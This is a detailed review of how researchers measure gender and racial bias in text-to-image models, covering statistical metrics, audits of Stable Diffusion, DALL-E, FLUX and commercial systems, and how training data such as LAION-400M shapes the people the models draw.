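Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew women in 2.6% of its images for the prompt "a photo of the face of a CEO". Zheng and colleagues use a figure of 33.0% for women's share of American chief executives, so the gap is −30.4 percentage points. Measuring the gap in points can make a large distortion look small. If 5% of the people in a trade are women and a model draws 1%, the gap is only 4 points, but women's share of the images is a fifth of their share of the trade.

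With more than two groups, an auditor can use entropy, which measures how evenly the images are spread:

H = −Σ p_g × log₂(p_g)

where p_g is the share of group g. Suppose 100 images show 70 White, 15 Asian, 10 Black and 5 Latino people. The entropy is 1.32 bits, and the maximum for four groups is 2 bits. Entropy ignores which group is which, so 70 Black and 10 White people would score the same.

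The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the shares with any target q:

KL = Σ p_g × log₂(p_g / q_g)

The score is zero when the shares match the target exactly. For the same 100 images, it is 0.68 bits if the target is an even split, but only 0.09 bits if the target is a population that is 60% White, 10% Asian, 20% Black and 10% Latino. Some researchers swap p and q, which gives a different number that becomes infinite if any group in the target has no images. Scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same version.

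Classifier errors carry over into all of these scores. *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2021) describes an experiment that measures this effect on image sets whose true shares are known. The experiment computes each score from the true shares and again from the classifier's labels, then takes the difference.

Some scores labeled "bias" don't count people. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) tested 103 models with prompts for 100 random objects. Its score rises, for example, when a model asked for an apple also draws a tree. A model could therefore do well on it and still draw every doctor as a man.

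### How much could the result change by chance?

For a share p measured on n images, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

When a group makes up 50% of the images, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of 9.8 percentage points either way, and a sample of 500 gives 4.4. Comparing two models takes more images because both shares are uncertain. With 100 images each, a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. A model that produces no women in 500 images could still produce them about 0.6% of the time.

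Another problem is that random variation inflates scores that can't be negative. In a sample of 100 images, a perfectly balanced model will differ from an even split by 4 percentage points on average. Large audits also produce false alarms. If an auditor tests 62 jobs at the 95% confidence level, about three will look skewed even if none is.

Correcting for classifier errors slightly widens the margin of error. In the earlier example, with 12% observed in 100 images, the corrected estimate is 11.4% with a margin of about 7 points. The correction changed the estimate by only 0.6 points, so at this sample size the auditor would do better to generate more images than to worry about the classifier. At 10,000 images, the margin and the correction are about equal.

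None of this accounts for the wording of the prompt, which can matter far more than the number of seeds. Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 images for each of four attorney prompts. The sampling margin for each prompt is below 5 points, but the share of women varies by 56 points across the four. Treating the phrasings as a random sample of ways to ask for an attorney gives a 95% interval for the average share of women of about 4% to 77%. This interval is crude, because it rests on only four values and the phrasings aren't really a random sample. Still, it is a better guide to the uncertainty about "attorney" in general than the two-point margin from pooling all 2,000 images. Testing more phrasings would narrow the interval far more than adding seeds.

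Rahman and colleagues base a decision rule on this uncertainty. The auditor sets the target and a tolerance in advance, then computes an interval for the largest gap across the guidance scales tested. If the whole interval lies within the tolerance, the evidence supports the claim that the model is fair for that prompt. If the whole interval lies above the tolerance, the model fails. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive. When the target was an even split and the tolerance was 10 points, Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on a lawyer prompt, with an interval of 37 to 47 points. The result for a scientist prompt was inconclusive even with 1,000 samples, because the interval ran from 7 to 17 points.

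To save time, Rahman and colleagues took those samples from a small network trained to predict CLIP's gender scores, and did not generate the images. Their intervals account for sampling error but not for errors in CLIP's or the small network's scores, so the lawyer result is more reliable than the exact bounds of its interval.

### A test without group labels

Every method described so far requires a person or a program to decide whether each image shows a man or a woman. *T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this step. Its Text-to-Image Association Test is based on psychology's Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, but it uses the similarity between images instead of reaction times.

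To test whether a model links careers to men and family to women, they generate neutral images from prompts such as "a person focusing on career". They also generate versions in which a word such as "man" or "woman" replaces "person". CLIP's image encoder converts every picture into an embedding. For each neutral image x, the association score is

Asc(x) = average cos(x, male images) − average cos(x, female images)

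where cos is the cosine similarity, which is higher the more alike two embeddings are. If a neutral career image has an average similarity of 0.80 to the male versions and 0.76 to the female ones, its score is 0.04. The test then subtracts the average score of the family images from that of the career images.

To check whether the difference could be due to chance, Wang and colleagues shuffle the career and family images into two random groups 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled difference is larger than the real one. They also divide the difference by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives an effect size called Cohen's d. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

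On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the career and family test gave d = 0.64 (p < 0.001), a medium-sized link between careers and men. The science and arts test gave only d = 0.19 (p = 0.20), and Wang and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't show this stereotype. But in their own human check, students who looked at 20 neutral images associated 75% of the science images with men and only 30% of the arts images, a wider gap than for careers (75%) and family (40%). The sample was small, but counting the students' answers seems to have revealed a difference that the embedding test missed. Across all the concepts checked, human ratings and the test's scores had a moderate rank correlation (Kendall's tau = 0.55).

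The test works on images where no face is visible, and it can detect stereotypes in clothing or surroundings that a count of men and women would miss. This also makes its scores harder to interpret. If the "woman" images often show kitchens, a neutral picture of an empty kitchen will score as female. A score of 0.026 also can't be converted into a share of women. The test still has the problem of shared bias because it relies on CLIP to judge similarity. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the encoder adds biases of its own.

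### Finding associations that nobody listed

All of these methods test only the associations that the auditor thought of. Some newer ones search for others.

OpenBias, which D'Incà and colleagues published in 2024, starts from a collection of captions. A language model reads them and proposes possible biases, the image model generates pictures, and another model answers questions about what the pictures show. The auditor doesn't need to list the biases in advance, but Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues point out in *MineTheGap* (2025) that the captions still limit the search. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports a detection accuracy of 31.1% for OpenBias and 91.6% for its own method. The benchmark was built for that competing method, using images that annotators had selected because they contained the target biases, so the figures may not apply to an ordinary audit.

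In *BiasDora*, Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) put about 400 descriptions of people into prompts such as "an image of a pierced person", generate ten images for each prompt, and have another model caption the images in neutral terms. They then look for words that are unusually frequent in the captions for one description, using tf-idf, a score that gives less weight to words that appear for many descriptions. The results include links between Mexicans and sombreros and between English people and tea.

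Most of these are stereotyped depictions of a group that the prompt names. But a few of the descriptions aren't demographic, and those reveal associational bias. For example, Raj and colleagues found that images of educated people were linked to Asians. The method can't distinguish whether "black" in a description of a lawyer refers to the person or the suit, as Raj and colleagues acknowledge. It will also tend to miss a model that draws white men for almost every prompt, because tf-idf discounts words that appear everywhere.

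Cohen and colleagues use an automated search to find prompts that produce biased images. A language model writes a set of random prompts, and the method scores each for bias and keeps the most biased. The language model then writes variations on those, so that "a doctor" might lead to "a dentist", and the cycle repeats with some new random prompts added. To score a prompt such as "a photo of a nurse", the method has a language model list different readings of it, including male nurses and nurses of various races. It then uses CLIP to check whether at least one generated image matches each reading. If no image resembles a male nurse, the prompt counts as biased. The score also detects biases unrelated to demographic groups, such as FLUX.1 Schnell's tendency to put nurses in masks.

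To check their score, Cohen and colleagues compared its ranking of occupations with how lopsided each job is in US labour statistics. The rank correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.68 for an earlier method, but it fell to about 0.62 when they replaced CLIP with either of two other encoders. This is weak support for the score, because even a perfect measure of the images would disagree with labour statistics wherever the images differ from the real workforce.

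The automated search in *Exposing Hidden Biases*, called Bias-Guided Prompt Search, builds each prompt word by word to produce a chosen group. A language model, with instructions not to mention gender, proposes ways to continue the prompt. For each candidate prompt s, the method computes

score(s) = log P(s) + λ × log(average P(man | s))

P(s) is the probability that the language model assigns to the text, and including it keeps the prompt readable. The second term estimates how often the prompt would produce an image of a man, and λ sets the weight of that term. Finishing every image would take too long, so small classifiers estimate the gender partway through generation from the image backbone's internal activations, and the method averages their estimates over ten random starts. It keeps the ten best candidates at each step and extends them until the prompts are complete. Generating one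 prompt takes about 2.4 minutes on a high-end graphics card.

With λ at 100, prompts from the search gave 91% men on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 69% for prompts that the language model wrote without guidance. Searching for prompts that produce women instead raised their share from 27% to 66%. The search also raised the share of men on two versions of the model modified to reduce bias, from 59% to 76% on one and from 44% to 67% on the other. Individual phrases also changed the results. "Artist" alone gave 58% men, adding "focusing intently" raised this to 79%, and adding "ethereally beautiful" gave 84% women.

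The search also covered activities, objects and places. For activities, unguided prompts gave 35% men and 35% women, and the search for male-biased prompts changed this to 73% and 7%. The result for objects is less convincing. Unguided prompts gave 10% men and no women, presumably because most of the images had no readable face. The search raised men to 54% but also raised women to 26%, so the share of men fell among the people the classifier could label. The search therefore mainly found prompts that produce visible people.

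The discovered prompts may also not all be neutral. A language model removed those that revealed the person's gender, which were 17% of the male-biased prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at the higher setting. Yet the published examples include a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being", which states the doctor's gender, and an engineer in a red dress, which suggests a woman.

On newer models, simply telling the language model to write subtly male-biased prompts worked better than the guided search. This produced 81% men on Flux and 79% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 68% and 71% for the search's best results. These tests used one random start per candidate instead of ten to save computing time, which may have weakened the search. Both methods chose prompts to skew the images as much as possible, so the percentages show how far innocent-looking details can push a model. An auditor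 still needs an ordinary sample of prompts to estimate what users typically get.

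## Who appears when the prompt names a job, an activity or an emotion?

The first audits mostly tested jobs, because governments publish the share of women in each job, which auditors can compare with the images. In the images that Bianchi and colleagues generated with Stable Diffusion in 2022, all the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were female, and 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the American workforce.

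In the United States, a larger share of cooks than of chefs are white, but Stable Diffusion drew most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, so Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the images also reflect a job's prestige. One pair of jobs is weak evidence for that, especially when the method sorts every face into one of three races.

The researchers also tried prompts that described people. "A person cleaning" produced only faces with stereotypically feminine features, "an emotional person" produced white women, and words for crime and poverty produced darker skin. The researchers describe these images without counting them, so it is hard to say how strong the associations were.

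*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) covered more jobs. The study collected 50 images per job from DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion, and three crowdworkers labelled each image. The share of women was within five percentage points of the share in the American workforce for 8 of 43 jobs with DALL-E 2 and 7 with Stable Diffusion. The test is strict, because with 50 images even a model that matched the workforce perfectly would miss the five-point band by chance about half the time for an evenly split job. But such a model would still pass far more often than these two did.

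Across jobs, the share of women in the images correlated with their share of the workforce at 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion, so both models ranked the jobs in roughly the right order. But they got the shares themselves wrong. DALL-E 2 drew almost no women as CEOs or programmers. The order also had exceptions, as Stable Diffusion overrepresented women among pilots and police officers. DALL-E 2 drew no Black people for 72% of the jobs, and Stable Diffusion drew none for 37%.

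### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

These models are several years old, and newer ones might do better. Gupta and Brown (2026) tested this in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, using four generations of Stable Diffusion. They wrote five neutral prompts for each of 20 jobs and generated 20 images per prompt, for 2,000 images per model and 8,000 in total. DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, labelled the person in each image as a man or a woman.

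Men made up 77.0% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.3% from version 2.1, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance, but the rise in SDXL and the fall in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium are too large for that.

The overall share hides a more interesting change. Gupta and Brown split their list into ten jobs that men have historically dominated, such as engineer and pilot, and ten that women have, such as nurse and librarian. Their averages imply the following shares of men, give or take a point:

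| | Ten "male" jobs | Ten "female" jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 80% | 19% | 61 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 94% | 60% | 34 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 96% | 59% | 37 points |
| SDXL | 97% | 66% | 31 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 95% | 45% | 50 points |

Nearly all of the improvement in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium comes from the "female" jobs. For the other jobs, 95% of the people it drew were still men, and its pilots were 98% male, compared with 80–88% in the older models. So it drew men less often overall, but associated particular jobs more strongly with one gender.

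Whether this counts as progress depends on the target. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium comes closest of the four models to the actual workforce, with a share of women that falls short by an average of 20.4 points, compared with 27.1 for version 1.5. But it is no closer to an even split, with an average distance from 50% of 29.1 points, compared with 28.9 for version 1.5.

All four models draw a larger share of men than the labour market has, in both men's jobs and women's jobs, and they separate the two lists less than the labour market does. This also doesn't fit a simple stereotype account, on which models exaggerate the share of men in men's jobs and of women in women's jobs. Women are 82% of American social workers, but the three older models drew between 20 and 29% women, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew 55%. Women are 48% of scientists, but between 1 and 18% of the scientists in the images.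 Cleaners, florists and hair stylists were more often men than women in all four models, although the lowest figure for florists, 51% men, is too close to half to be sure. Gupta and Brown count six such jobs, but in their figures the share of men among teachers, social workers and librarians drops below 50% in at least one model.

Some of the workforce figures are doubtful. The baseline for "cleaner", 46% women, is an average of janitors (29%) and maids and housekeepers (89%), so the right number depends on which job the word refers to. The figure for scientists combines physics (about 20% women) and psychology (about 75%).

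The gender labels are a bigger worry. One of the two authors checked 50 images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48, but that is a small sample for 80 combinations of job and model. Gupta and Brown had also set DeepFace to return a label even when it found no face. The results for nurses look suspect. Gupta and Brown report 35% men among the nurses from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 40 to 42% from the other three models. Seshadri and colleagues tried four phrasings of the prompt on version 1.4, a very similar model, and found no men among the nurses. Bianchi and colleagues found none either. The most likely explanation is that DeepFace labelled many women as men. If so, some of the florists and hair stylists it labelled as men are probably women too.

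The comparison between generations is more reliable because the same program labelled all four. Gupta and Brown also conclude that newer models react more strongly to wording, since the spread across the five phrasings rose from 9.6 to 13.3 points. That rise is weak evidence because, with 20 images per phrasing, chance alone produces a spread of about 11 points when the true share is 50%, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has more jobs near 50%.

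### What newer models do

Gupta and Brown also ran a pilot on OpenAI's GPT-image-1, which is newer than Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024), generating 20 images for each of five jobs. Men made up 100% of construction workers, 80% of programmers, 70% of firefighters, 65% of cleaners and 35% of nurses. The average is 70% (the paper states 68.5%), compared with about 84% for the same jobs in the four open models. But most of these figures have a margin of error of around 20 points, and the pilot used only one phrasing of the prompt.

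*BAFIS* (2026) tested job prompts in English and German on DALL-E 3, FLUX.1-dev and Playground v2.5. DALL-E 3 generated equal numbers of men and women overall, while Playground generated about 70% men for the plainest English prompts. The study found no increase in bias compared with German labour statistics. However, an even total can hide opposite skews in individual jobs, and these three models are no longer new.

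The best evidence on recent commercial models concerns an even simpler prompt. In January 2026, Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures of a person in four wordings, with 400 images per wording from each model. These are the shares of women:

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
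|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |

Two leading products therefore had opposite defaults, and swapping one term for a near-synonym reversed the majority in OpenAI's model. Both models produced about 96% white people. The average apparent age was 26.5 for Google's model and 31.7 for OpenAI's. The labels again come from DeepFace, but it found a clear face in every picture, and ordinary classifier error couldn't produce gaps this large.

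There is less evidence about the newest systems. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 image generators, including FLUX.2, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro, in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*. Their main prompts state the person's sex and ethnic or national group, so the results concern how attractive the faces are, not who appears by default. The results also suggest caution in using automated scores to compare model versions. According to scores from software trained on real photographs, the gap in attractiveness between Midjourney's faces and photographs of real people shrank by more than half from version 6 to version 8, but human raters saw it grow from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale.

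### Everyday activities

Most of what people do in pictures isn't a job. The largest study of everyday prompts is by Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. It covers 3,217 prompts of four kinds:

- 1,405 activities, which American crowdworkers had listed as things they had recently done
- 737 places, from a standard collection of scenes
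- 500 common physical objects
- 575 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

Girrbach and colleagues used a language model to turn each item into a phrase such as "a person who is baking bread" or "a person at the hospital". Each prompt came in five versions, beginning with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". They generated 40 images per version from each of five open models: two FLUX.1 models, two Stable Diffusion 3.5 models, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. That makes 200 images per prompt and model, and about 3.2 million in total.

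One program then found the people in each image and cut them out, and a second labelled each cut-out as female, male or unclear. Cutting people out keeps the background from influencing the label, so an ambiguous person isn't labelled female because they are in a kitchen. Girrbach and colleagues dropped images that showed no recognisable man or woman, or showed both. If a model had fewer than 100 images left for a prompt, they dropped that prompt for that model. About 2.3 million images remained. They grouped similar prompts and averaged the share of women in each group across all five models.

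| Kind of activity | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Care | baby care 88%, volunteering 82%, pets 81% |
| Indoor housework | laundry 68%, dishes 66%, making the bed 65%, cleaning the bathroom 62%, vacuuming 56% |
| Outdoor housework | watering the lawn 46%, mowing it 15%, other outside work 5% |
| Work and money | teaching 63%, writing 59%, job applications 46%, job interviews 41%, regular work 34%, money in general 24% |
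| Technical activities | computer gaming 9%, car maintenance 8% |
| Sport and exercise | yoga 83%, football 2% |

Prompts about care and machines produced the most lopsided gender splits. For physical effort, the split depended on the activity. The models drew mostly women doing yoga and almost only men playing football or working outside the house. Prompts about crafts and shopping also produced mostly women (85% and 83%), while prompts about watching television produced mostly men (13% women).

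Pictures of indoor housework seem less skewed towards women than the stereotype suggests, with women in 56% of the vacuuming pictures. But that share is higher than usual for the five models, which drew more men than women overall. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and the faster version of FLUX.1 generally drew more men doing housework than the other three did.

Among activities related to work and money, the models drew mostly women only for teaching, writing and work with animals. Three-quarters of the people drawn for the "money in general" group were men, though it includes prompts such as "worrying about money and time", which describe something everyone does. When the prompt named a workplace, the models also drew mostly men in factories, mines and most kinds of office, with higher shares of women in call centres and at reception desks.

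This may help to explain a contrast in the results on cleaning. Prompts for cleaning as a household activity produce more women than men, and in 2022 they produced only women. The job title "cleaner" produced 80 to 92% men in Gupta and Brown's study. DeepFace's errors may account for part of that gap. But if prompts about paid work tend to produce men and prompts about housework tend to produce women, the same task could produce different people depending on whether the prompt presents it as a job.

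Places in general skewed heavily towards men. Women made up 7% of the people in places related to cars, 7% on baseball fields and 9% in industrial places. Schools and classrooms had the highest share of women, at 68%. Smaller details can affect the gender of the people more than the place does. In examples from *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, additions such as "pink", "child" or the act of reading, rather than the places, made the people mostly female.

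Prompts naming objects had the weakest gender associations, and most produced fairly close to 40% women. The share was highest for underwear and swimwear (83%) and jewellery (77%), and lowest for metal objects (21%) and vehicles (26%). Musical instruments were surprisingly low at 27%. The models drew more women with flutes and violins, which people tend to associate with women, than with drums or guitars, but these stereotypes shifted the share up or down from a starting point that was already mostly male.

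The activities and jobs that produced more images of women were largely the same across the five models, and the larger models were not noticeably less biased than the smaller ones.

These results are more trustworthy than most in this field because each figure is based on hundreds or thousands of images and five phrasings, and the labelling software was right on 228 of 229 hand-labelled photographs. Those photographs showed real people, however, and generated images may be harder to label. The filter also removed more than a quarter of the images, and its exclusion of pictures showing both a man and a woman affects prompts about parties or families much more than prompts about mowing.

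A few groups are also misleading. One is 98% male, but its prompts describe activities with a son, so they aren't neutral. Another, on rubbish and cleaning, averages 42% women only because it combines spring cleaning, for which the models drew women, with taking out the rubbish, for which they drew men.

Most activities also lack an equivalent of workforce statistics. American men probably mow lawns more often than women do, but without knowing how much more often, nobody can say whether showing 15% women exaggerates the gap. Girrbach and colleagues hypothesize that the models exaggerate gender gaps in activities as they do in jobs.

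### Back to jobs, with better labels

The same study's results for 575 occupations add to the doubts about Gupta and Brown's figures. On average, 96% of the people its five models drew in nursing jobs were women. One of those models was Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, for which Gupta and Brown reported 42% men among nurses. If that figure were right, the five-model average could be at most about 92%, even if the other four models drew only women. The two studies used different phrasings and settings, but the simplest explanation is again that Gupta and Brown's study labelled some women as men. Social-service and veterinary jobs were each 90% female, so male majorities in women's jobs look much less common than Gupta and Brown's figures suggest.

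A weaker version of their finding still holds. Girrbach and colleagues had workforce figures for 365 of the jobs. In 79 to 88% of the jobs held mostly by men, depending on the model, the images showed an even larger share of men than the workforce. In jobs held mostly by women, the two versions of FLUX.1 exaggerated the female majority just over 60% of the time. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium did so in only 41% of these jobs and showed a smaller share of women than the workforce in the other 59%. The same stereotype can therefore produce too many women in one model and too few in another, because each model also has its own general tendency to draw men.

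At least one job is an exception to the male default. Three of the five models drew dentists mostly as women, though women make up only about 40% of American dentists.

### Traits

There are no workforce statistics for adjectives, so researchers compare the images with what psychologists know about human stereotypes. Psychologists often find that people associate men with competence and women with warmth. Naik and Nushi's results for DALL-E 2 seem at first to fit this pattern. They used 50 images per adjective, and words such as "intelligent", "rational" and "decisive" produced only men. Women equalled or outnumbered men for just five words: "sensitive", "affectionate", "warm", "supportive" and "harmonious".

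But "gullible", "boastful" and "self-critical" also produced only men, and none of these words suggests competence. DALL-E 2 drew 70% men for the bare prompt "person", so a better description is that it drew men unless the word was strongly associated with women.

Fraser and colleagues took 16 pairs of opposite traits from a psychological model that sorts stereotypes into three dimensions: agency (powerful or powerless), beliefs (modern or traditional) and communion, roughly warmth (friendly or unfriendly). They used surveys of North Americans to make predictions in advance, for example that high-agency words would produce older, lighter-skinned men and that warm words would produce older, lighter-skinned women.

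The predictions held only in part, and results differed across the three systems. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion drew more men for cold words than for warm ones, as predicted, while DALL-E 2 showed no significant gender difference on any dimension. In DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, some words produced lighter skin where the surveys had predicted darker. For example, "threatening" did so in both systems, and "untrustworthy" and "dishonest" in one each. Warm words tended to produce younger people, also the opposite of the prediction. A few associations recurred in all three systems: "poor" tended to produce darker-skinned men, "traditional" darker-skinned women, and "likable" younger people.

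Each word had only 12 images per system, which gives a margin of error of up to 28 percentage points, so results for single words mean little unless they recur across systems. The tests on whole dimensions pool more images, but with 27 tests, one or two would look significant by chance. Fraser and colleagues call the results preliminary. Even so, the results are good evidence against the idea that image models simply copy a human stereotype.

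In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) grouped traits into positive ones, such as "smart" and "attractive", and negative ones, such as "ignorant" and "poor". In Stable Diffusion 1.5, women made up 61% of the people for positive traits and 9% for negative ones. In FLUX.1, they made up 32% and 12%. The racial mix hardly differed between positive and negative traits in either model. In Stable Diffusion, 79% of the people were white for positive traits and 81% for negative ones. Since "poor" was one of the negative words, this seems to conflict with what Fraser and colleagues found, but averaging over many words can hide a strong association with one of them.

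### Emotions

The same study has figures for emotions. Porikli and Porikli used prompts such as "a photo of a sad person", had several people label the results, and again sorted them into positive and negative:

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5, positive | Stable Diffusion 1.5, negative | FLUX.1, positive | FLUX.1, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 45% | 85% | 90% |
| Black | 27% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
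| East Asian | 10% | 12% | 0% | 10% |
| Latino | 0% or 3% | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| Middle Eastern | 0% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Women | 48% | 28% | 65% | 50% |
| Children | 7% | 1% | 5% | 30% |

The paper reports the share of Latino people for positive emotions as 3% in its text and 0% in its table. By either figure, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew far more Latino people when the emotion was negative, and it also drew somewhat more Middle Eastern people. But the share of Black people fell from 27% to 3%, so the results don't fit a general link between minorities and negative emotions. Viewers also often disagree about who looks Latino, Middle Eastern or white, so some of the shift could come from how the people in the images were labeled.

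FLUX.1 doesn't show the shift. For negative emotions, its share of Latino people fell to zero and its share of white people rose slightly. The two models also differed on actions. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of Black people was 16% for positive actions such as studying and 45% for negative ones such as fighting, while in FLUX.1 it was 18% and 15%. The racial findings therefore describe one model from 2022 and may not apply to others.

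Porikli and Porikli don't say how many images of emotions they labelled. They generated about 50 per topic, but every FLUX.1 percentage for emotions is a multiple of five. That would be unlikely with hundreds of images, but a sample of 20 would always produce it. If each group had 20 images, the fall in women from 65% to 50% could easily be chance.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* also found more men for negative emotions, which makes the gender result more believable than the rest. It found that these faces were older and whiter too. But in the other study, they were less white in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and many more of them were children in FLUX.1.

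Sorting emotions into positive and negative may hide differences in the gender stereotypes attached to them. Sadness, fear and anger are all negative, but people commonly associate anger with men and sadness with women, so an average over the three depends on how many prompts the researchers wrote for each. Bianchi and colleagues got images of white women from the word "emotional" alone, but negative emotions produced mostly men in a closely related version of the same model. A convincing test would report each emotion separately and compare it with a neutral face from the same model.

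## Where do the associations come from in the training data?

An image model is trained to remove noise from pictures. Learning what share of doctors are men helps with this task, so the model learns a share even though nobody specifies one.

Suppose a picture is a single number, +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and 75 of every 100 pictures captioned "doctor" show men. During training, the developers add random noise to the number, and the network guesses the original. The penalty is the square of the error, so the best guess is the average of the possible originals, weighted by how likely each one is. If the noisy number fits a man and a woman equally well, the best guess is

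0.75 × (+1) + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5

With equal numbers of men and women, the guess would be 0. The model makes many such guesses in a row to generate a picture, and their lean towards +1 turns more of the random starts into men. If the guesses are right at every noise level, 75% of the starts end up as men.

A model learns what to draw for a caption from the training pictures with similar captions. Pictures captioned "a female doctor" nearly all show women. Captions that omit gender, such as "a doctor examining a patient", accompany pictures of both men and women, so the model learns a mix. This mix can differ from the mix in all pictures of doctors, since people may mention a doctor's gender mainly when it is unexpected.

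The share affects the best guess only at some noise levels. In a nearly clean picture, the person is plainly a man or a woman, and the best guess is the same whether men make up 50% or 80% of the data. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, show that the information comes from intermediate noise levels, where the groups overlap and ambiguous pictures are common. They also limit how wrong the learned share can be:

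(learned share − true share)² ≤ loss / sensitivity

The loss measures how far the network's guesses are from ideal ones across all noise levels, and the sensitivity measures how fast the loss grows as the learned share moves away from the true one. If the ratio of loss to sensitivity is 0.0025, the learned share is within five percentage points of the true share. The noise schedule sets how quickly training adds noise, and a badly chosen one can lower the sensitivity, so the model may learn too large a share for one group even though the loss is low. The proofs cover simple mathematical mixtures, so they explain how a model can learn shares, but they do not guarantee that a model trained on web photographs will learn them correctly.

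Real models roughly follow their training data. Perera and Patel (2023), in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, trained face generators that take no prompt. A model trained on a dataset with 55.3% women generated 58% women. Another, trained on a dataset with 51.4% men and 57.5% White people (the rest were Black), generated 54% men and 66% White people. The majority in the output switched from women to men when the majority in the data did, so this kind of model has no built-in tendency to generate men. All three majorities were larger in the output than in the data, but models trained on balanced datasets of different sizes drifted towards women in some cases and men in another, so part of the increase may be variation between training runs. Sampling settings also affect the skew. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, varied them on the same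 trained model and got some sets of images that were more skewed than the training data and others that were less skewed.

### Who is in LAION-400M?

If models learn the mix of people in captioned pictures, the next step is to count those people. Girrbach and colleagues did this for LAION-400M, a list of links to captioned pictures. Some links no longer worked, but the team recovered about 376 million pictures with their captions.

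A detection program found 276.8 million people in the pictures. Girrbach and colleagues dropped the smallest figures, which left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million pictures. One annotator checked the detections in 200 pictures and found them correct in 82.5%. In 10%, the program had marked something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone.

To label gender, Girrbach and colleagues first used three AI models that can read images to sort a sample of three million people into female, male, mixed (for cut-outs with several people) and unclear. They kept 100,000 cases, nearly all of which the three models had labelled the same way, and used them to train a smaller classifier to label everyone in the collection. The classifier was right 97.2% of the time on held-out cases, but this is probably too high for the whole collection, because the three models had also labelled the held-out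 cases the same way. On two other collections, labelled by people, its accuracy was 95% and 90%.

The method for race was similar, except that the caption also had to contain a matching word, such as the name of a country. The three models agreed with the caption for 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% for "Latino", so the classifier learned to recognize Latino people from an unusually selective set of pictures.

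Men made up about 42% of the people and women 35%, or 1.2 men for every woman, and the rest were mixed or unclear. A model that copied this ratio for a word with no gender association would draw about 55% men, so the surplus of men alone can't explain a prompt that produces 90% men.

Only 17% of the pictures showed both men and women. A caption describes a whole picture, so if the picture shows only men, every word in the caption becomes associated with men. A picture of a male and a female surgeon associates "surgeon" with both men and women.

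About 28% of the people looked White, four times as many as in the next largest group, Black people. The classifier found no clear sign of race for more than half. In testing, it put White people in this unclear category more often than it did other people, so the true White share is probably higher. Girrbach and colleagues also labelled CC12M, a separate collection of 12 million captioned web pictures, and found a similar mix with somewhat more White people. The imbalance seems typical of pictures gathered from the web this way.

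To find themes that nobody had listed in advance, researchers had an AI model describe each person. They then matched the descriptions with about 2,400 topics using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a text's embedding into recurring features. Sports were more common among the top topics for men than for women. Firearms and the military were prominent for Middle Eastern men, while the topics for White people included generic ones such as health, ageing and flowers. Some matches are plainly errors. The top two topics for Black women were "curriculum" and "curling", probably because the descriptions mentioned curly hair.

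### Crime words and negative captions

Girrbach and colleagues found every caption containing one of 63 words related to crime, such as "burglar", "fraud" or "arrest". They compared the people in those pictures with the people in the collection as a whole, leaving out pictures where the group was mixed or unclear.

| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
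| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes, so a group can grow sharply and still be a small part of the total. If men were half of the baseline, a 57% rise would bring them to about 79%. A group that made up 2% of the baseline would reach only about 6% after a 206% rise.

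The pictures don't necessarily show criminals. The list includes "prosecution", "warrant" and "homicide", which could caption a picture of a lawyer, a detective or a victim, and "battery", which on the web usually means the kind that powers a phone. But if "thief" and "arrest" mostly accompany pictures of men, a model trained on captioned pictures can learn to draw men for those words, whatever the men were doing. The same process could be one source of the darker-skinned faces that Bianchi and colleagues got from Stable Diffusion for words about crime.

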